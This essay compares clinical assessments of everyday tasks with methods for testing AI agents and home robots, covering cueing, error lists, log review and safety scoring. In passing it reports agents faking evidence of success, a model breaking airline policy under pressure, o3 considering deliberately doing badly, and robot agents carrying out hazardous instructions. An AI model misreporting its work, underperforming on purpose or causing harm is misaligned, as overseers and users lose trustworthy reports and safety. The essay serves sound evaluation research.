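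Under the NAT rules, nobody would have pointed to the cupboard in the invented tea attempt. The examiner would have repeated the instructions after the robot had stood still for one minute and ended the test after three, with no tea served. If the robot had been opening cupboards instead, the examiner would have let it continue. The result would show more clearly what the robot can do alone, but not that one small gesture is enough to get it going again.

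Both tests make an exception for physical weakness. In the NAT, the examiner may help someone with a weak arm to open a jar once the person has clearly reached for it, even if it is the wrong jar. The EFPT examiner doesn't mark people down for physical help that a motor impairment makes necessary. A tester who wants to know whether a robot can plan could likewise loosen a tight lid for it. But the robot's buyer will care whether it can open the jar by itself, so the report should list this help separately.

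Other therapists decide for themselves when to help. In the IADL Profile, a test in people's own homes and neighbourhoods, the therapist gives the person $20 and asks them to prepare a meal for guests, which involves getting dressed to go out, shopping and cooking. The therapist gives as little help as possible and bases it on the task, the error and the stage the person has reached. *When minimal assistance is not enough* (Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues, 2026) analysed videos of 40 older adults taking the test, 19 with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment and 21 with no diagnosis.

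Therapists gave verbal help 126 times, to 31 of the 40 people. The most common kind was a hint, such as pointing out that the meal was for three people, not two. For 13 people, including six with no diagnosis, light help was eventually not enough and the therapist had to step in more directly. One person with Alzheimer's disease kept walking past an item on the shopping list. After two prompts failed, the therapist said where the butcher's section was.

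Therapists who work this way also reduce their help when they can. In *Providing Verbal Assistance When Assessing Individuals Living with a Traumatic Brain Injury*, three therapists described varying how long they waited before giving a cue and how explicit they made it. If a cue worked, they gave a vaguer one at the next difficulty so that the client could take back control of the task.

That is probably closer to how a good relative helps at home than the EFPT's fixed steps. It is also harder to copy, because two therapists may step in at different moments. A difference between two scores may then come from the helpers rather than the people being tested. A language model playing the helper would have the same problem. A model that gave more help would make every agent look better, so fixed rules are safer for comparing agents.

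### Help in tests of AI agents

The closest proposal to the EFPT in AI testing is the "assisted evaluation" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It would measure how much user involvement an agent needs to succeed, instead of its success rate. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver who only clears obstacles and signs off important actions. At the highest level, the user is an observer with an emergency off-switch.

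The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent without help. An agent that reaches the mark gets the highest level. If it falls short, a standby user, either a person or another AI system, approves or refuses its actions in the next round. If that isn't enough, the user gives advice in the following round, and so on until the agent passes. The user keeps a log of the help, and the tester assigns a level from it. An agent at the lowest level would need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there. They have not published results from the procedure.

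Like EFPT examiners, Feng and colleagues look for the least help that is enough. But an EFPT examiner increases the help within one attempt, at the step where the person is stuck, while Feng and colleagues increase it across whole rounds. Their procedure gives an agent one overall level, so a reader would have to check the logs to find out which step caused the trouble.

The other difference, which matters more for safety, is that the standby user in an assisted evaluation helps when the agent asks, while an EFPT examiner steps in without being asked. The invented tea robot could have asked where the sugar was, but it would not have asked about the hob, because it had not noticed that the hob was on. A tester who helps only on request will miss the problems the agent doesn't know it has, and those are often the ones that matter most to the person living with the agent.

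*FlashAdventure* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on what help changes. It tests agents on 34 old browser adventure games, which they play by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, with 1,000 steps per game. The best agent finished two games (5.88%). The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, hints that spelled out the sub-tasks it had to do.

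In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the agent reached every milestone in 758 turns with the hints, but only one in 1,000 turns without them. In an office escape game, it failed to reach even the first milestone with or without the hints. A test without hints would have recorded both games as failures. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the agent could carry out a plan in the first game once it had one, but could not work out the complex patterns behind the puzzles in the second.

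That conclusion rests on only two games. The hints were also explicit from the start, roughly level 3 on the EFPT scale, so nobody knows whether a vaguer prompt, such as the open question a therapist would have tried first, would have been enough to help the detective.

The same experiments show why a tester needs a good rule for deciding when an agent is stuck. Agents in these games often revisited the same places and repeated the same actions. A rule that gives a cue after a ten-second pause would never have given them one, because they never paused. Some agents, by contrast, think for more than ten seconds before making a good move. The NAT's rule, which depends on whether the person is making progress, would work better for both kinds of agent if the tester set the time limit to suit the agent's normal speed.

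A limit on the total number of steps is a poor way to decide when to stop a test. Given unlimited steps, people finished 97% of the games, but they finished only 51% within 1,000 steps. Under that limit, many capable players would have failed only because they were slow. A tester could keep a generous overall limit to control costs, as the NAT does with its 30 minutes, and stop earlier only if the agent is no longer making progress.

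### Trying each cue on a copy of the stalled agent

A clinician can never be quite sure which cue helped. If a patient finds the sugar after an open question and then a gesture, the gesture may have prompted this. The patient may also have just needed a few more seconds to respond to the question, or may have been about to find the sugar anyway. The clinician can't return the patient to the moment before the first cue and try something else.

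When a digital agent stalls, a tester can save everything, including the state of the website or simulated kitchen and the agent's memory of the attempt so far. The tester can then start many copies from that point and give each copy one cue or none. Ahn and colleagues already do something similar when they score a game. They have a second agent take over from the player's final position and click around to check which milestones the player reached.

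In another invented example, the tester makes 80 copies of the tea robot in a simulated kitchen, all stalled at the sugar, and splits them into four groups of 20. In the group that gets no help, three copies find the sugar anyway, because language models do not always make the same choice. Four find it when the tester gives only the NAT's uninformative reply, to do the best they can. Five find it when the tester asks an open question about what the tea still needs, and 17 find it when the tester points to the cupboard.

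Five successes out of 20 is so close to three that the question may have had no effect. With samples this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49% after the question and from 3% to 38% with no help. For pointing, the plausible range is 62% to 97%, well above both. So the robot most likely recognized that it needed sugar and lacked only the location.

The uninformative reply serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. Any message from the observer implies that somebody is watching and that the agent should keep going, which might be all the help needed by an agent that had wrongly decided it was finished. The tester should therefore credit a cue only with what it adds beyond the effect of the uninformative reply.

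This method also deals with a problem the EFPT can't avoid, which is that a cue for one step can give away information about others. When the tea robot opens the cupboard for the sugar, it may also see the biscuits, the spare teabags and other things it has to find later, so the kitchen is no longer unfamiliar. An observer who asks whether everything is safe tells the robot that something probably isn't. With copies, the tester can use the cued runs to answer the question, then discard them and take the unaided scores only from runs in which nobody helped.

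The wording of the cue still needs care. "What does the tea still need?" is an open question, but it implies that the tea isn't ready. Testers should publish their exact words, because a slightly more helpful phrase could move an agent from a 3 to a 1.

Copying has practical limits. A simulated kitchen can restart from any moment, but in a real one, a person can put the cup and the salt back without getting the water back to the same temperature. On a live website, an agent may have placed an order before it stalls. For physical robots, evaluators can realistically either run the cue trials in simulation and confirm the main result with a few real attempts, or use the EFPT's increasing levels of help in a single attempt and accept that the effects of individual cues will be hard to separate.

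Restarting at the stall can also be too late. If the robot forgot the instruction about sugar while it was filling the kettle, a cue at the cupboard addresses the stall but not the forgetting that caused it. A tester who suspects this can also restart from earlier points and look for the last one from which the robot usually succeeds without help.

### Questions that should not cost points

Under a strict reading of the EFPT scale, an agent that needs an answer from the observer has needed help, so it should score worse than one that carries on alone. That is mostly reasonable for patients, because the test supplies everything they need. But an AI agent often lacks information that only the person it works for has. The tea robot can't find out by searching the kitchen whether its owner is trying to cut down on sugar. A robot that asks has behaved better than one that guesses, even if the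 guess is right.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a low level of autonomy in their scheme doesn't prove that an agent is weak. A capable agent may stop for approval before every important action because its developer wanted it to. Their examples of legitimate reasons for contacting the user include missing passwords and actions with serious consequences.

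Before the test begins, the tester can settle what counts as help in most cases by listing what the agent cannot discover for itself, such as the owner's preferences, passwords and permission to spend money. The observer answers questions about these freely, and the answers don't count as cues. If the agent should have asked and didn't, that counts against it. If it asks about something it could have found or worked out, the answer counts as help and is scored at its level on the scale.

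The location of the sugar falls between the two. The robot could have searched, but a sensible guest in an unfamiliar kitchen would ask after checking two cupboards. The score should at least distinguish a robot that asks from one that stands still until somebody notices. Both score 2 for organisation because someone has to point to the sugar, but the owner of the robot that asks can stay in the next room until it calls.

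## Recording what went wrong

The EFPT's rules would give the invented tea robot the same score whether it picked up the salt never, once or five times. To measure how often it confuses the two jars, a tester first needs a rule for what counts as an error.

### Steps at the end, errors as they happen

The NAT examiner keeps two records. The first is a checklist of steps, which the examiner fills in when the task is over. It has six steps for the toast and coffee, four for the present, and ten for the lunchbox and schoolbag. The second is a count of errors from a short list for each task. The examiner notes errors as they happen, and they count even if the person corrects them. The score sheet combines the percentage of steps accomplished with the errors to give each task a score from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 18 on the whole test. Higher scores are better.

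One lapse can count against the person twice. Suppose someone closes the flaps of the gift box before putting the gift in. The examiner records an error at once, and it stays on the sheet even if the person later reopens the box, puts the gift in and gets credit for that step. If they never reopen it, they also get no credit for the step. Keeping corrected errors on the sheet makes sense because the person may not notice the same mistake next time.

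Schwartz and colleagues gave the test to 100 patients with a stroke or traumatic brain injury and to 28 people with no neurological condition. The patients averaged 10.9 points and the comparison group 17.3. The patients made 4.3 errors on average, ten times as many as the comparison group's 0.43. Two-thirds of the patients scored below 14, and nobody in the comparison group did.

In the comparison group, 71% scored a perfect 18, so the test doesn't distinguish one able person from another. A benchmark that most agents complete has the same limitation.

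Some errors were much better than others at distinguishing low-scoring patients. Among the lowest-scoring patients, 34% got the toast steps out of order at least once, for example by spreading jam before toasting the bread, compared with only 2% of the highest-scoring patients and 4% of the comparison group. With similar data on agents, a tester short of time could look for the few errors that best distinguish weak agents and ignore the rest.

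### A list of nearly 200 errors

The NAT also has an optional Comprehensive Error Score, which lists nearly 200 separate errors under ten types. Scorers need a video to use it. Six of the types are enough to describe most of what goes wrong in a kitchen:

- **Omission:** leaving out a step, such as never putting cream in the coffee.
- **Sequence error:** doing steps in the wrong order, such as switching on the toaster before putting the bread in.
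- **Substitution:** using the wrong object, such as garden secateurs in place of scissors.
- **Perseveration:** repeating a step that is already done, such as sugaring the coffee, buttering the toast, then sugaring the coffee again.
- **Addition:** doing something that is not part of the task, such as packing a screwdriver in the lunchbox.
- **Gesture error:** using the right object with the wrong movement.

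All of these except omissions are commission errors.

Raw counts of different error types are misleading because the tasks offer more chances to make some errors than others. The score sheets list 35 possible step omissions but only 16 possible gesture errors. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend a standardised rate, calculated by dividing the number of errors of each type by the number of that type listed on the sheets, then multiplying by 100. Someone who makes four omissions and two gesture errors gets 11.4 for omissions and 12.5 for gesture errors, so they are slightly more prone to gesture errors despite making twice as many omissions.

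Nobody can list every possible addition, so the scorer divides the number of additions by the number of objects on the table. An AI tester would need the same kind of correction before comparing results from different kitchens, because a robot that picks up the only wrong jar available has done worse than one that picks up one of twenty wrong jars.

The longer list recorded about twice as many errors as the short one in 46 of the patients. But the two scores ranked the patients similarly (a correlation of −0.83, negative because a high error score is bad), and they gave the same result for 83% of patients on whether the patient was impaired. So the short list is usually enough to detect a problem, but the longer one is worth the extra work when somebody has to decide what to do about it.

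### Leaving a step out and doing it wrongly

Research on dementia suggests that omissions and commission errors reflect different impairments, which is a reason to record them separately. *Empirically-Based Interventions for Error Monitoring Deficits in Dementia* (Bettcher, 2010) describes a 2008 study in which different types of error on everyday tasks formed separate statistical groups and were associated with weaknesses on different mental tests. The number of steps a patient leaves out is therefore a poor guide to the number they do wrongly.

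Tania Giovannetti, a psychologist at Temple University, and colleagues explain this with their goal-control model. In this model, people leave steps out when they lose all or part of the goal because their memory or knowledge of the task has faded. They make commission errors when they still have the goal but can't control their actions well enough to keep to it.

Evidence from vascular dementia, which particularly affects executive functions, only partly fits the model. According to Bettcher, these patients did as well overall as patients with Alzheimer's disease but made more errors when tempting distractors were on the table, which looks like poor control. But they also completed fewer steps, which is harder to explain if control affects only commission errors.

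The pattern also appears outside dementia, though the explanation may not apply there. In *Commissions and Omissions Are Dissociable Aspects of Everyday Action Impairment in Schizophrenia*, Devlin, Giovannetti and colleagues (2014) gave the NAT to 54 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Omissions again formed a separate group from some of the commission errors, but neither group was linked to particular mental tests. The study therefore supports counting the two separately, but doesn't show what causes either.

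For AI agents, the model is most useful for suggesting experiments. If the invented tea robot left the hob on because it had lost that part of the goal, a written list of the eight steps should help. If it reached for the salt because of poor control, moving the salt to another shelf should help, and the list should make no difference. A tester can try each change separately on copies of the robot. The results might differ from those for people, because an agent can fail to act on an instruction it still has access to.

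### Errors caught halfway

Someone who reaches for the secateurs, stops, and takes the scissors has made what researchers call a microslip, a wrong action begun but not completed. Neither of the NAT's error lists includes microslips, and the manual specifically rules out scoring someone for picking up a distractor and putting it down again.

Bettcher, Giovannetti and colleagues (2011), in *To err is human, to monitor divine*, added microslips to the Comprehensive Error Score to study how well people notice their own errors. They coded videos of 38 people with Alzheimer's disease. They counted an error as detected if the person commented on it ("oops" was enough), tried to fix it, or fixed it. People may notice an error without showing it, so the method probably undercounts detected errors.

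The 38 people made an average of 18.2 errors each, detected about a third of them, and corrected 83% of those they detected. They therefore had more difficulty noticing errors than fixing them. In an earlier study that Bettcher describes, people with dementia detected 34% of their errors and healthy people detected 74%.

Microslips made up about 12% of all errors but more than a third of the detected ones. This is partly because a microslip is by definition an error that someone breaks off, which always counts as detected. Including microslips will therefore make an agent look better at catching its mistakes, so testers should report the detection rate with and without them.

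The same 38 people also did the tasks with the objects laid out from left to right in order of use, the distractors set apart, and a sign telling them to check their work. This setup reduced their errors from 18.2 to 13.2, but the share they detected hardly changed (33% and 37%, a difference that could easily be chance).

Bettcher had more success with a training session of about ten minutes before each task, using pictures and a video of the steps. People who had the training, and kept the pictures in front of them, made fewer errors and detected a larger share of those they made.

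The psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes may explain the difference. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, so the result looks wrong to them. In a mistake, the plan is wrong, so the result looks as they expected. Tidying the table mainly prevents slips, and only someone who knows the task can spot a mistake.

### The tea attempt on a score sheet

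Under the NAT's scoring, the invented robot accomplished seven of its eight steps, or 87.5%. It gets no credit for turning off the hob because the observer did that. The salt doesn't lower its score. The stall over the sugar doesn't count as an error either, so it would appear only in the record of help.

The longer list would add one omission, giving a standardised rate of 12.5 (one of eight possible). Counting microslips as well would bring the total to two errors, of which the robot detected only the one that could have spoiled the tea. The undetected error could have started a fire.

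A useful record of each error would include its type, whether the robot noticed it, and when the robot corrected it. Bettcher divides corrections into those made before the error was complete, immediately afterwards, or after some other action. The last kind matters most when a hob has been left on, because it keeps burning until the robot turns it off.

Watching someone make one cup of tea isn't enough to establish how often these errors happen. A step left out once could be a fluke or a habit, and an assessor can only tell which by watching more attempts.

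### When most of a task is not enough

A score of 87.5% makes the robot seem to have almost succeeded. Such scores are common in tests of household robots, and they can be much higher than the robots' completion rate.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes A²-MEAS, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics. The researchers tested it on BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks. The benchmark's Q-score is the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfied. On the public version, A²-MEAS had a Q-score of 0.64 but completed only 45.4% of its 1,000 attempts. On the official hidden version, the figures were 0.50 and 32.05%. The hidden test is fairer for comparing entrants, but the team had to use a much smaller coordinating model to fit the organisers' memory limit, which may account for some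 of the drop.

The gap between Q-score and success rate was widest on a few tasks. Storing food had a Q-score of 0.84, but only one attempt in ten succeeded. Assembling gift baskets had a Q-score of 0.65, and no attempts succeeded.

Simple arithmetic shows how such gaps arise and why they widen as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot gets each of the eight tea steps right 90% of the time, and the steps don't affect one another. It will average 90% in partial credit, but it will get all eight steps right in only 43% of its attempts (0.9⁸).

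The Q-score and the success rate are both worth publishing. Developers can see from the Q-score that food storage needs better reliability, while a task with a score near zero needs a different approach. A buyer mostly needs the success rate. Neither figure shows which condition failed, and partial credit treats a missing spoonful of sugar and a hob left on as equal losses unless someone weights them differently. The Q-score also describes only the state of the house, so it can't record microslips, corrections or steps that somebody else did for the robot.

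### Error lists for AI agents

AI researchers have begun to write their own error lists, mostly for software agents. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Their scheme has 65 types in 16 families. For each failure, they also recorded the stage of the work, the ability involved, and whether the fault lay with the agent, its surroundings or both.

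The last of these has no real equivalent in the NAT, where the examiner has already checked the table and loosened the lids. An agent's surroundings often fail. Li and colleagues attributed 47.5% of the GitHub failures to outside causes, such as a service that had changed or was unavailable. That share may reflect what programmers report as much as how agents fail, but it is too large to ignore. If the hob's knob had jammed, the invented robot's omission would have been recorded the same way, and more training would not have fixed it.

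*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses error types to help agents recover during a task. Its program checks an agent's last five steps for three kinds of failure: actions the system can't execute, lack of progress, and reasoning that the agent's observations don't support. Lack of progress includes repeating earlier steps, planning without acting, gathering more information than the task needs, and stopping too early or too late. When the program finds a failure, it looks up lessons from similar failures and passes them to the agent.

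This let the researchers test whether detailed labels are useful. On WebShop, a mock online shop, the agent's average reward was 0.33 out of 1 when the program chose lessons at random. Matching lessons to the broad kind of failure raised this to 0.43, and matching them to the detailed label as well raised it to 0.50. The agent was a small model with 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may need the lessons less. Still, this is direct evidence that knowing the type of error helps to fix it, and more direct than any from the clinical studies of error types.

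*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined when errors happen in 1,794 attempts by coding agents at 89 tasks, using seven models from 2025. In each of the 1,184 failed attempts, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median was step 7 for the deciding error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign.

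In one attempt, an agent tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without any message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came 21 steps after the failed command. In Reason's terms this was a mistake rather than a slip, because the agent's actions were consistent with its false assumption. Unchecked assumptions of this kind were the most common cause of failure, at 30.7%. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, the closest equivalent to a patient's omission, caused 14.9%.

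Errors were also common in successful attempts, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of them. When errors produced visible warnings, agents responded to at least one warning in 92% of successful attempts, but did so before it was too late in only 37% of failed ones. These agents, like the patients, depended on noticing their errors, so a plain count of errors would miss much of what separated success from failure.

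Zhao and colleagues traced each failure back to a single decisive error, so their percentages cover only the errors that ruined attempts. An NAT scorer records every listed error, including those that turn out not to matter. Recording them all is better for safety, because an error that was harmless in one setting may do harm in another.

This table sets the clinical types beside their nearest equivalents in agents. The tea examples are invented.

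| Clinical type | Home robot making tea | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves the hob on | Ignores a stated requirement, or stops too early |
| Sequence error | Pours the water before heating it | Starts building before checking that it is in the right folder |
| Substitution | Puts salt in the tea | Uses the wrong tool |
| Gesture error | Shakes the milk carton instead of pouring | Uses the right tool but writes the request wrongly |
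| Perseveration | Adds sugar, then milk, then sugar again | Repeats a search that has already found nothing |
| Addition | Puts a biscuit in the cup | Drifts into work nobody asked for |
| Microslip | Picks up the salt and puts it back | Drafts a wrong command and drops it before running it |
| None | Reports adding sugar when it has not | Invents a tool's result, or fakes evidence of success |
| None | Can't turn the hob off because the knob has jammed | Sends a correct request to a service that is down |

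The most serious gap in the clinical list of errors is that it has no category for invented results. In 26% of the failed attempts that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success on false evidence, usually after the attempt could no longer succeed. Some patients with memory disorders also describe things that never happened, but the NAT doesn't score what people say about their actions, because the examiner can see what they do. An agent's owner often sees only its report, so a tester should record separately whether the agent's account of its work matches what it did.

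### The case for reading the logs

A person or program has to read the trajectory before any of these errors can be recorded on a score sheet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers should do this routinely. An agent can pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding the answer on a blog, or fail because the test is faulty. It can also reach a correct result but do something along the way that nobody would accept from an agent at work.

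Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. Reading the logs of 13 models, they found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. In others, the instructions were ambiguous or the mock airline's database was wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model got right on every repeated attempt rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

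Those two averages imply that the models almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, so half the test had been measuring almost nothing. However, the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every model failed. This is a good way to find faults that make agents look worse than they are, but it would more easily miss faults that let a bad attempt pass.

The logs also showed differences that the scores did not, and that a company choosing a model would want to know about. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models now, had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the airline's policy when customers kept pushing.

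Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that better tests would make log reading unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The airline example partly supports the objection, since careful test authors could have avoided many of those faults, but the faults were found only by reading the logs.

Recording what went wrong is useful even if one accepts another objection, that only results matter in real life. A test has to predict future behaviour, and a result reached by luck or a dangerous route may not happen again. If the tea robot makes good tea once, that is weak evidence that it will do so in another kitchen.

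The third objection is that reading logs takes too much work. Logs can be enormous, and the language models that read them make errors too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that people can learn more from reading a few logs closely than from running many extra attempts. Their own practice suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a model flags possible errors and a person checks them. How far such checks can be trusted is a separate question.

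A tester who reads the logs can even find something like a microslip. In one test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's model o3 considered doing badly on purpose but then answered honestly, so its result was identical to that of a model that had never considered doing badly. The tester should probably treat this as the NAT would treat the salt, by writing it in the notes and leaving the score unchanged.

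### When an unusual route looks like an error

A scorer with a list of errors may penalise a method just because it is unfamiliar, which a program that checks only the outcome would not do. For example, if the invented robot put the milk in before the tea, some people would call that a sequence error, although others consider it the correct way to make tea.

The NAT deals with this mainly by scoring only the behaviours on its list, which allows sensible alternatives. A person may fix the bow to the present with sticky tape instead of removing its backing. Closing the empty box is not an error if the person seems to be checking whether the paper fits and later puts the gift in. Any reasonable attempt to cover the gift is good enough. Examiners can note other odd behaviour for the patient's family or therapist, but it doesn't affect the score.

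This doesn't remove the problem entirely. Spreading jam before butter counts as an error, even though the toast is edible. Scorers also have to guess what someone intended to decide whether they were "checking the fit". And a closed list suits three fixed tasks on a fixed table much better than it suits an agent with the whole internet to work with, because the agent can make errors that nobody imagined when writing the list.

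AI testers could still borrow the practice of keeping the score separate from the notes. An action would count as an error only if it broke an instruction, made a later step impossible or left something damaged. By that rule, putting milk in first is fine unless the owner asked for it last, and pouring the water before heating it is an error. Anything else strange would go in the notes, where a reader might spot a new kind of failure and add it to the next version of the error list.

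For doubtful cases, testers of digital agents can again use copies. Ji and colleagues restarted agents from 200 points at which their program had detected a failure, and let one copy of each carry on without help. A third of those copies recovered anyway. A tester could likewise run copies from just after an unusual step and compare them with copies that took the usual route. If both groups finish equally often, and neither causes damage or leaves a hazard behind, the step was not an error.

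## Scoring safety lapses

The NAT's checklist gives leaving the hob on no more weight than forgetting the milk, but a therapist deciding whether someone can go home would not treat the two as equal. Clinical tests record safety in different parts of the score, which affects whether someone reading the results will notice a fire risk.

### Three ways to score safety

The EFPT examiner scores five components in each task, including judgement and safety. Strokengine's list of the test kit includes at least one deliberate hazard, a pan whose handle gets hot enough to need a pot holder.

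Because the examiner adds the component scores together, a person can have a serious safety lapse and still get a good total. Suppose the examiner has to turn off the stove for someone who needs no other help. That person scores 5 for safety on the cooking task and 5 out of 100 on the whole test, which is better than the average of 7.9 for people after a mild stroke.

Safety is even harder to pick out in an AMPS score, because the therapist gives each of the 36 skills a single rating from 4 to 1 that covers effort, efficiency, safety and independence together. On Stroke Lab's *AMPS（作業遂行技能評価）評価シート* (2026), a Japanese scoring sheet, a 4 means no sign of strain, danger or inefficiency, while a 1 means a marked problem that is either dangerous or extremely inefficient. A person who nearly scalded herself could therefore get the same rating as a person who took extremely long to find a spoon.

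New testers can't adopt the AMPS itself. Its only supplier withdrew it in 2023, and no further training courses are on offer, according to *AMPS (Assessment of Motor and Process Skills)* (2024), a notice from Britain's Royal College of Occupational Therapists.

In PASS, the therapist scores safety, independence and adequacy separately, each from 0 to 3, with higher scores being better. Adequacy covers how efficiently the person worked and how good the result was. This table gives the safety grades from *Evaluación de la ejecución en las destrezas de cuidado propio*, a Spanish-language guide to the test, with invented examples for the tea robot.

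| Score | What the therapist saw | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe performance | The robot turns off the hob as soon as it has poured the water |
| 2 | Minor risks, but no help from the therapist | The robot adds milk and sugar first, then comes back and turns off the hob |
| 1 | Risks, and help from the therapist to prevent injury or damage | The robot serves the tea with the hob on, and the observer turns it off |
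| 0 | Risks so severe that the task had to stop or a therapist had to take over | The robot lays a tea towel on the lit hob, and the observer ends the test |

The guide recommends covering the independence and safety marks before judging adequacy, so that they don't influence the judgement. Testers of AI agents could go further and have a different scorer make each of the three judgements.

Separate scores are worth the trouble only if they can vary independently. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills* summarises a 2001 study in which they did. It compared 56 older women who had knee osteoarthritis with 57 who didn't. On the more complex household tasks, the women with osteoarthritis scored significantly lower for independence (2.86 against 2.93) and adequacy (2.63 against 2.78), but their safety scores were almost identical (2.95 against 2.96). A combined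 score would have made them look less safe than they were. However, both groups' safety scores were so close to the maximum of 3 that there was little room for a difference.

The invented robot has the opposite pattern, a good result with poor safety. Hiding this in a combined score is more dangerous.

### What happens when the observer steps in

Driving tests offer a model for recording interventions. In *EEG-Based Neurocognitive Metrics May Predict Simulated and On-Road Driving Performance*, a study of older drivers, a driving examiner and an occupational therapist each marked 186 items as pass or fail. The therapist also kept a separate record of critical errors, the moments when somebody had to intervene. Interventions could be physical (using the passenger-side brake or grabbing the wheel) or verbal (giving any warning or instruction that was not in the script). The assessors considered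 these errors along with the scores and comments when they classed each driver as safe or unsafe, so a driver who passed nearly every item could still be classed as unsafe because of a single use of the passenger-side brake.

An intervention prevents the accident but also hides what the driver would have done next. The driver might have braked half a second later. Similarly, once the observer turns off the hob, nobody can find out whether the invented robot would have gone back to it.

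The score then depends partly on how long the observer is willing to wait. An observer who turns off the burner after ten seconds gives the robot a 1 on the PASS scale, while a calmer one might see the robot come back unprompted and give it a 2. Testers should therefore decide in advance when the observer must act, for example when the robot leaves the kitchen with a burner lit, or as soon as anything flammable is near the flame. They should also record how long the hazard had lasted and what the observer did about it. If there is time, a spoken warning reveals more than turning off the burner, because it shows whether the robot can deal with the danger once told about it.

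A clinician may not let a hob burn to see what a patient does, and stepping in hides whether the patient would have turned it off. In a simulator, a tester can start 20 copies of the robot from the moment when the observer would have stepped in, and let them run without intervening. If all 20 turn off the hob within a minute, the robot is slow to tidy up. If none do, it has probably forgotten the hob or never noticed that it was on.

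### Checking safety while the task is going on

A check at the end of a task can miss a danger that was present only during the task. *IS-BENCH* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. The plate is clean at the end, but the apple has already touched the dirt.

IS-Bench has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, each with a safety condition. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before a risky step. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it. The rest must be met after a risky step, such as turning off a stove the agent has turned on before the task ends. A program checks the conditions at the relevant steps and at the end. An attempt is a success if the agent reaches the goal, and a safe success if it also meets every condition that its actions triggered.

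The two rates differed widely, even though the instructions reminded the agents to consider hazards. GPT-4o succeeded in 81.3% of tasks but succeeded safely in only 33.8%. The corresponding rates were 78.8% and 42.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 76.3% and 38.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures illustrate what the scoring method can detect but shouldn't be used to judge today's agents.

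The agents were much better at clearing up a hazard than at preventing one. GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out from its own list of past actions that the stove is on, but has to spot an oil bottle beside the burner in an image. A tester who checked only whether the stove was left on would have missed how often GPT-4o failed to prevent hazards.

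The researchers also tried telling the agents to list the hazards before planning. On average, this raised the share of conditions met by 9.3% but lowered the success rate by 9.4%. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks unsafely (20.0%, down from 47.5%), but its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%, so its overall success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited more, as its safe success rate rose to 52.5% and its overall success rate fell only to 75.0%.

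When the researchers told the agents exactly which conditions to meet, GPT-4o's safe success rate doubled to 67.5%. So it could often act safely once somebody else had found the hazards. An owner could fix some of the problem by giving the agent a list of hazards, but only those the owner has thought of.

### Instructions an agent should refuse

Every task in IS-Bench can be completed safely. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to tasks that can't. In one scene, the agent is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the door's path, so the only safe response is not to carry out the instruction.

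The test has 91 hazardous scenes in six categories: fire, contact with heat, collisions and falls, electricity, poisoning, and damage to property. The researchers took the hazards from a British guide to inspecting homes, international guidance on child safety in products, and home-insurance surveys, so they are less likely to have missed a common household danger than if they had relied on their own ideas. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft their safety principles, then filtered the list by hand.

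An attempt counts as harmful if the dangerous state occurs at any moment, even if the agent then stops. The simulator can't represent fire, heat or breakage, so "harm" means reaching a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner.

Chang and colleagues tested twelve agents that use language models to control a robot arm. Overall, the agents refused because of the danger in 27.3% of hazardous attempts, failed without causing harm in 35.3%, and caused harm in 37.4%. They did far better when the researchers only asked them whether an instruction was risky. Ten of the twelve correctly judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time when they controlled the arm (72.2% each). GPT-6 Luna judged 95.6% of the instructions risky and then caused harm in 63.4% of its attempts. Asking agents about safety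 evidently can't replace watching them act, and therapists don't rely on questionnaires for the same reason.

In 48.7% of the harmful attempts, the agent's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, the agent saw a danger and went ahead anyway, sometimes while guarding against the wrong thing. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, put medicine next to a baby while taking care to keep the arm clear of the baby. Poisoning had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of attempts, probably because putting down a closed bottle looks harmless.

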